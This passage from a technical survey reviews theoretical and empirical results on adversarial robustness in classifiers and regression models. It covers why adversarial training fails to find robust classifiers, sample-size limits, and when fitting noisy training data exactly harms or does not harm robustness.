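A second theorem of Li and Li supports the view that training is the cause. Each input in their model consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal, which is +a·w or −a·w depending on the class, where w is an unknown unit vector. The other patches contain random noise perpendicular to w. The attacker can change only the signal patch, moving it along w by slightly less than a.

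A single convolutional filter equal to w classifies every attacked input correctly. It ignores the noise, and the attacker can weaken the signal but not reverse it. Li and Li prove that adversarial training of a two-layer convolutional network, with enough filters to memorise the data, nevertheless ends with a robust test error of about one half or more. Training goes through three stages:

- The network learns w well enough to classify the unperturbed inputs.
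- Learning of w almost stops, because the loss on unperturbed inputs is now low and attacked inputs contain very little signal.
- The network fits the attacked training inputs by memorising the noise in each one.

New inputs contain different noise, so the memorised patterns don't help on them. The ordinary test error is still close to zero because the full signal is strong enough to classify them correctly. In this model, the network could represent a robust classifier but training did not find it, so a lack of expressive power cannot be the cause of the high robust test error.

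The theorem depends on a very strong attack that leaves only a tiny fraction of the signal, and on an activation function that raises its input to a power. In a simulation with 20 training inputs, the network's accuracy under attack was 100% on the training set and 17.5% on the test set. Its accuracy on unperturbed test inputs was 98.5%. But the simulated attack had a radius equal to a, which is enough to erase the signal completely. No classifier can have an expected accuracy above 50% under such an attack, so the simulation doesn't show that training failed to find a robust classifier that exists.

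### Samples may run out before parameters do

Prach and Lampert use almost the same construction as Li and colleagues to show that robustness can require exponentially many samples. The first d − 1 coordinates are random signs, an arbitrary function φ of these signs gives the label, and the last coordinate encodes the label in a value small enough for an attacker to erase. The training set gives φ only for the sign patterns it contains, so a learner has to guess the rest. With n samples in ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 dimensions, the learner's average robust accuracy over all φ is below 51%, whatever model it uses.

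For n = 50,000, this takes only 23 dimensions. The first 22 coordinates have about 4.2 million sign patterns, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. With two positions per axis, the parameter bound of Li and colleagues is only 2^(22/6) ≈ 13. Even a lookup table with an entry for every pattern would be smaller than many image classifiers. In this example, the lack of samples prevents robust learning at a dimension far too low for the known bound on network size to matter.

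*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) proves that, for some distributions that a two-layer ReLU network needs width at least W₀ to express, any network that minimises the training loss on fewer than about W₀ samples is likely to generalise poorly. It also proves that if fitting the training set robustly is much harder than fitting it non-robustly, robust test accuracy has an upper limit that may be low.

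To see which requirement matters on real images, Prach and Lampert trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They measured certified robust accuracy, the share of images on which the correct class scores far enough above the others that no attack within a given radius can change the prediction. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255, doubling the training set raised this accuracy on test images by about five percentage points, with total computation kept equal by training for more epochs on smaller sets. More computation on the same images helped much less.

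The architecture stayed the same in these comparisons, so a network of that size can be more robust than the one trained on fewer images. The networks were also large enough to fit the existing training set. A fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but note that this result concerns the training set and that much larger datasets would benefit from larger networks.

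Bartoldson and colleagues' formula similarly predicts that more parameters alone would reduce the loss of their best network only slightly. This doesn't refute Li and colleagues' conjecture, because if robustness required 10^500 parameters, making a network ten times larger would also change very little.

### How closely CIFAR-10 resembles the grid

In both constructions, an ordinary classifier can get the label from a tiny feature, while the large features determine it in a complicated way. Prach and Lampert looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-10 by splitting the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them.

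Without the first 512 of the 3,072 components, the images keep only about 2% of their variance, but a standard network still reached about 85% test accuracy on them. Using only the last 1,024 components, which contain 0.02% of the variance, test accuracy was 39%. These small features are useful for ordinary classification, but an attacker can easily overwrite them.

The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variance. With only these components, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 97% certified accuracy on training images, but a standard network reached only 43% ordinary accuracy on test images. When Prach and Lampert combined the first 16 components with those from 513 onwards, ordinary test accuracy was 86% and robust test accuracy was 35%.

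The resemblance to the grid is only partial. This dataset lacks components 17 to 512, and one of the paper's networks reached 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself, which keeps them. The middle components therefore seem to contain much of the information that a robust classifier can use.

### When a small robust network is enough

Li and colleagues leave open which reasonable assumptions would allow networks of polynomial size to reach low robust test error, but their construction suggests one. The attack moves each of the first d − 1 coordinates by less than half the distance between grid positions, so a network can undo it by rounding each coordinate to the nearest position. A staircase with ten levels takes 18 ReLU neurons per coordinate, or about 55,000 neurons for d = 3,072. A second network then computes φ from the rounded coordinates.

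If a network of polynomial size can compute φ, the combined network is robust and has polynomial size. The exponential size needed on the grid therefore comes entirely from the complexity of φ. High dimension and a small offset from the hyperplane don't require an exponentially large network when the rule is simple. For photographs, the corresponding question is how complicated the relation is between the class and the features an attacker cannot overwrite. This can't be determined from the measured separations, because they depend on the distances between images and not on the complexity of the rule that assigns the labels.

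## When fitting the training data exactly makes robustness worse

Real training sets contain wrong labels and noisy measurements, and a model that fits such a set exactly also fits the errors. Many large models that do this perform only slightly worse on new data, despite the predictions of classical statistics, and researchers call this benign overfitting. For example, Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, studied the maximum-margin classifier, the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. They proved that with enough dimensions its ordinary test error is close to the best possible, even if an adversary chooses a small share of the training labels to corrupt.

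These results concern new inputs that nobody has altered. Under attack, the same overfitting can be harmful.

### A curve forced through noisy points

Suppose the true function is zero everywhere between 0 and 1, and we measure it at 100 evenly spaced points with noise of standard deviation 0.5. A curve can pass through every measurement and still be zero almost everywhere if it has a narrow spike at each point. If each spike is 0.000002 wide, together they cover 0.02% of the interval, and the mean squared error is at most 0.00005.

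If an attacker can move each new input by up to 0.001, one input in five is close enough to a measurement to be moved to the top of a spike. The mean squared error rises to 0.05, at least a thousand times its previous value. At radius 0.005 the attacker can move every input to the top of a spike, and the error equals the noise variance, 0.25. At radius 0.05 the attacker can choose the tallest of ten spikes for most inputs, and the error is about 0.95. Narrower spikes would reduce the ordinary error further but would not help against the attacker, who could still move inputs to the tops.

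### Error rates with and without exact fitting

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, calculated this cost for all methods that fit their training data. Their n training points follow the model

Y = f*(X) + ξ,

where the inputs X spread fairly evenly over the cube [0, 1]^d and the noise ξ is normal with variance σ². The true function f* has smoothness β. For β up to 1, this means that f* changes by at most a constant times ‖x − x′‖^β between two inputs. A larger β also limits its derivatives. The adversarial risk of an estimate f̂ at radius r is

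R_r = E [ max over ‖X′ − X‖ ≤ r of (f̂(X′) − f*(X))² ].

The attacker moves the input, but the correct answer remains the value at the original input.

The minimax rate is the order of the risk that the best method can guarantee for every f* in the class. If the method doesn't have to fit the training data, the rate is

r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The first term is unavoidable because even f* gives a slightly wrong answer once the input has moved. The second is the usual error from learning f* from noisy samples. Chhor and colleagues proved in 2024 that exact fitting does not change the rate when there is no attack. Under an attack, exact fitting adds a third term, which is the expected largest value of ξ_i² among the training points within distance r of x, averaged over all x.

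The lower bound comes from the case f* = 0. An exact fit then equals ξ_i at each training point, and the attacker moves the input to the reachable training point with the most noise. For the upper bound, Peng and Yang take a good estimator and change its values only at the training points. A continuous version changes the values in tiny neighbourhoods of those points, as in the spike example.

The size of the third term depends on nr^d, which is roughly the number of training points within reach of a new input:

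- While nr^d is small, the term is of order nr^d.
- Once nr^d reaches order 1, the risk no longer tends to zero as n grows.
- Once nr^d exceeds a constant times log n, the risk grows like log(nr^d), and always predicting zero is eventually better.

For d = 1, β = 1 and n = 1,000, the ordinary risk is of order n^(−2/3) = 0.01. Without exact fitting, the risk stays at that order up to a radius of about n^(−1/3) = 0.1. With exact fitting, it does so only up to n^(−5/3) = 0.00001. In general, the first threshold is n^(−max(1, β)/(2β+d)) and, for d up to 4, the second is n^(−(4β+d)/(d(2β+d))). (Peng and Yang print min(1, β) in the first exponent, but max(1, β) follows from their rate.)

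In five or more dimensions, exact fitting can be harmless over a wider range of radii. If β is above d/(d − 4), the unavoidable r² term is larger than nr^d until r reaches n^(−1/(d−2)), so the two rates differ only above that radius. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, this radius is 0.996, almost the full side of the cube. The rates are of little use for such data, however, because the ordinary term n^(−2β/(2β+d)) is 0.986 for β = 2. Peng and Yang conclude that no network that fits its noisy training data closely can reach optimal robustness, but their theorem supports this only at radii where the two rates differ.

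The rates stay as bad as for an exact fit even if the fit may miss each training value by up to a fixed multiple of σ. This harm disappears only when the allowed error is at least a constant times √(log n), which is about the size of the largest noise values.

### More data, taller spikes

Adding training points puts more spikes within a fixed attack radius. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size" and observed it in simulations. They drew inputs uniformly from −2 to 2, added noise of variance 0.5 and compared six methods at several radii. The table gives the median error over 100 runs with 80 training points and f*(x) = x³ − x.

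| Method | Fit to the training data | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | not forced | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved towards the data | within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, moved towards the data | within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Smallest-norm ReLU network | exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

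The first three methods are equally accurate without an attack because they differ only at the training points. The singular kernel gives a training point unlimited weight as the input approaches it, which forces an exact fit. With f*(x) = x + cos(3x) and r = 0.1, raising n from 80 to 300 reduced the ordinary local polynomial's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but increased the singular-kernel method's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

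Peng and Yang also trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of cars from their weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and 92 for testing. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. The median test error under an attack of radius 0.1, on inputs scaled to [0, 1], more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. When the network used all seven predictors, the increase under attack was less pronounced, which is consistent with the weaker effect in higher dimensions. But the extra predictors also carry information, so dimension may not be the only reason.

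### Mislabelled points in classification

In classification, a wrong label is the equivalent of a noisy measurement. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) considers data that lie in K small balls of radius s, each containing inputs of one class. Each training label is flipped with probability η. If the training set is large enough, every ball contains at least one mislabelled point. A classifier that fits the training set is wrong at that point, and every other input in the ball is at most 2s away from it. An attacker who can move any input by up to 2s can therefore cause an error on every input.

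With K equally likely balls and a fraction η of labels wrong, n ≥ (K/η)·ln(K/δ) samples are enough for every ball to contain a mislabelled training point with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and δ = 1%, that is about 92,100 samples. Every model that fits the training data exactly then has a robust test error of 100%, whatever its type. Its ordinary test error can still be zero, because it may be right everywhere except at the mislabelled points.

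Robust memorisation makes mislabelled training points more harmful. It extends the wrong label to the whole ball around each mislabelled point, so the network misclassifies new inputs in that ball even without an attack. An attacker who can move inputs by the ball's radius can also push inputs into it from up to twice that radius away from the mislabelled point.

To test the mechanism, Sanyal and colleagues took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST and created 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to them. They flipped some of the labels and trained a network until it made no training errors. With pixel noise of variance 1, ordinary test error stayed close to zero over a range of flipping rates while error under attack rose sharply. With little pixel noise, the images of a class were almost identical, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both errors were low.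 In the network's last hidden layer, most adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training images of the opposite class.

The network took longer to fit these wrong labels than the correct ones. After 20 iterations it already classified the correctly labelled images well and had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 iterations, when it had also fitted the wrong labels. Early stopping can therefore help by leaving the wrong labels unfitted.

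Adversarial training also leaves some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained one network normally and another adversarially at radius 0.3. The first fitted every training label, while the second misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 received random labels and about 8,100 of those labels were wrong. The second network must have fitted about 7,000 wrong labels, so their conclusion that robust training ignores label noise overstates the result.

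On CIFAR-10, attacks that move a test image onto a mislabelled training image cannot explain robust test error at the usual radius of 0.031, because Yang and colleagues found no test image within 0.220 of a training image with a different label. Even if a network gave the wrong label everywhere within 0.031 of each mislabelled image, a test image would have to be within 0.063 of one for an attack to reach that region. Fitting a wrong label can still shift a network's boundary over a larger region, but the theorem does not cover this. Sanyal and colleagues note that real classifiers are far more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them.

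Their last theorem shows that leaving some training labels unfitted can improve robustness. The data lie in short intervals around whole numbers, and the true label depends on certain binary digits of the nearest whole number. A learner restricted to rules of this kind cannot fit flipped labels, so it takes the majority label in each interval and reaches zero robust test error. A learner that may use any union of intervals can fit every label and still have zero ordinary test error, but its robust test error is then at least 10%.

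### Harm without any noise

Fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves this for linear models with d dimensions and n samples, where d/n stays fixed as both grow. The inputs have independent standard normal coordinates, and the labels are y = θ* · x for an unknown vector θ* of length 1.

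When d is larger than n, many vectors fit the data. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest, which is the projection of θ* onto the space spanned by the training inputs. With d = 2n, this vector θ̂ has one component along θ* and one perpendicular to it, each of length 1/2.

The attacker may move an input by up to r in ℓ2 distance, but only perpendicular to θ*, so the correct answer does not change. If R is the ordinary squared error and p the length of the perpendicular component, the attack adds rp to the absolute error at every input. Averaging the square gives a robust risk of

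R + r²p² + √(8/π)·r·p·√R.

For d = 2n, R and p are both 1/2, so at r = 0.4 the robust risk is 0.766. If we multiply θ̂ by 0.75, it no longer fits the data and the ordinary error rises from 0.500 to 0.531, but p falls to 0.375 and the robust risk falls to 0.728. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the training loss, also shortens the vector, though not equally in all directions. Donhauser and colleagues prove an exact formula for its robust risk in the limit of large d and n, and the best λ is clearly above zero. Without an attack, the best λ is zero, because errors along θ* and perpendicular to it then count equally.

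This model uses ordinary training, whereas Donhauser and colleagues study adversarial training for classification under ℓ∞ attacks. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, so the true rule ignores all the others. As λ tends to zero, training leads to the classifier with the largest robust margin, which is the distance between its boundary and the nearest attacked training point. The training loss under attack goes to zero, but in simulations with 1,000 samples in 8,000 dimensions, a larger λ or early stopping gave lower error both with and without an attack.

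An ordinary ℓ∞ attack can push an input across the true boundary, which acts like label noise. At radius 0.1, this can happen to about 8% of the inputs. To rule this out as the cause of the overfitting, Donhauser and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks that leave the first coordinate unchanged, and the overfitting remained. They also derived equations for the robust error of both classifiers in the limit of large d and n, and the numerical solutions agree with the simulations.

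They conjecture that a large minimum margin requires many small weights. Among 1,000 samples, the smallest first coordinate is typically only about 0.001 in absolute value, so the true classifier has a tiny margin. In high dimension the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and a classifier can increase each point's margin by using that point's other coordinates. This spreads weight over thousands of irrelevant coordinates, all of which an ℓ∞ attack can exploit at once. A larger λ favours a high average margin instead, which needs fewer such weights. In the simulations, classifiers with more concentrated weights did have lower robust error.

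Wrong labels can reduce the unregularised classifier's robust error in this model. When Donhauser and colleagues flipped enough labels, no classifier could fit the attacked training set, and this error fell. Choosing the best regularisation strength λ still gave a lower robust error at every noise level.

### Exact robust fits that do no harm

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, reach the opposite conclusion for noisy labels. In their model, an input of class y is y·u plus independent noise in each coordinate, where u is the signal, and a small share of the labels is wrong. They prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still come close to the best possible error, both with and without an attack.

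The reason is that a training point's own noise affects that point's score far more than the scores of new inputs, as *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) explains for ordinary training. The averaging learner from Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model shows this effect with 50 training points in 100,000 dimensions, noise of standard deviation 1, a signal of length 30 and five wrong labels.

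- On a new input, the signal contributes 0.8 × 30² = 720 to the score in favour of the true class. The noise has a standard deviation of about 51.
- On a mislabelled training point, the signal contributes 720 against the assigned label, but the point's own noise contributes 100,000/50 = 2,000 in its favour.
- An ℓ2 attack of radius 5 changes any score by at most about 254, which is too little to change either answer.

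The classifier therefore fits the five wrong labels robustly and is still robust on new inputs. The attacker can't exploit the wrong labels because typical inputs are about 447 apart. ℓ∞ attacks are more dangerous because a change of about 0.06 in every coordinate can cancel the average score of 720. Chen and colleagues likewise find that the gap between robust and ordinary error can be larger for ℓp attacks with higher p.

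The theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes that the dimension d is at least of order n² log n, where n is the number of training points. For 50,000 points that would be about 2.7 × 10¹⁰, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With n fixed, the signal's length must also grow faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than √d.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* extends the analysis to a network with an attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. As in Li and Li's model, one of the M patches in each input contains the signal and the others contain only noise. Here the signal has length S and points in one of two perpendicular directions, depending on the class. All labels are correct, so the network can overfit the noise in the patches but not wrong labels. The outcome depends on the attack radius τ per patch:

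- Up to order S/log d_h, where d_h is the width of the attention layer, training proceeds almost as it would without an attack. The attention layer learns to favour the signal patch.
- Between that radius and a constant multiple of S, the attack cancels the attention layer's learning. The layer weights all patches about equally and the network behaves like a linear model. Training takes M times as long, and a good result needs more data or a stronger signal.
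- From τ = S upwards, every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25%.

In the first two regimes, the robust training loss can become as small as desired, and the robust test error is at most

exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/S)²),

where C is a constant and SNR is the signal length divided by the typical length of a noise patch. The limit on robustness actually comes earlier than τ = S. The two signals are √2·S apart, so at τ = S/√2 ≈ 0.71·S an attacker can move both to their midpoint, and no classifier can then do better than chance. The second regime must therefore end below that radius. The training points themselves can still be far enough apart for a robust fit, because their noise patches differ.

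The main synthetic experiments used an attack radius of 5% of S, which belongs to the first regime if we ignore constants. Training stopped when the loss fell below 0.01. The paper reports the same dependence on sample size and signal strength for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, after scaling each image to the same length and adding pixel noise. The synthetic inputs had 1,024 dimensions per patch, whereas the theorem requires about 6 × 10⁸ at these settings, again ignoring constants. The experiments therefore suggest that the pattern holds well outside the conditions the proof assumes.

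### Which assumptions decide the outcome

| Setting | Wrong labels or noisy values | Dimension | Attack radius | Exact fit under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and Yang, regression | yes | fixed, n grows | large enough to reach training points | harmful |
| Sanyal and colleagues, classification | yes | any | covers a cluster of training points | harmful |
| Donhauser and colleagues, linear models | not needed | proportional to n | moderate | harmful |
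| Chen and colleagues, linear classification | yes | far above n² | small compared with the signal | harmless |
| Two-layer vision transformer | only in the inputs | far above n² | below the signal strength | harmless |

Label noise alone does not determine whether fitting the training data exactly harms robustness. Chen and colleagues prove that an exact fit to noisy labels can be harmless, while Donhauser and colleagues find that an exact fit can do harm even without noise. When the labels are noisy, the distance between inputs matters more. In the settings of Peng and Yang and of Sanyal and colleagues, an attacker can move a new input onto a training point with the wrong label. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the training points are too far from new inputs for an attacker to do this.

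Signal strength explains the difference between the two linear classification results. Donhauser and colleagues keep d/n fixed, and many of their inputs lie close to the true boundary. In the models used by Chen and colleagues and the vision transformer paper, a strong signal keeps almost all inputs well away from the boundary, so the classifier can put some weight on noise without losing robustness. In Donhauser and colleagues' regression model, exact fitting isn't benign even without an attack. At d = 2n, its squared error is half that of always predicting zero.

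Whether exact fitting harms robustness also depends on the task. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) studies linear regression with noisy labels, where the true function is itself robust. Exact fitting can bring the ordinary risk close to the optimum while the adversarial risk grows without bound. Fitting the noise makes the weight vector long in directions in which new inputs vary little. The extra length hardly affects ordinary predictions, but an attacker can move inputs in those directions. In the averaging example, an attack changed the score by up to 254 without changing the predicted class, but in regression the same change would be a large error.
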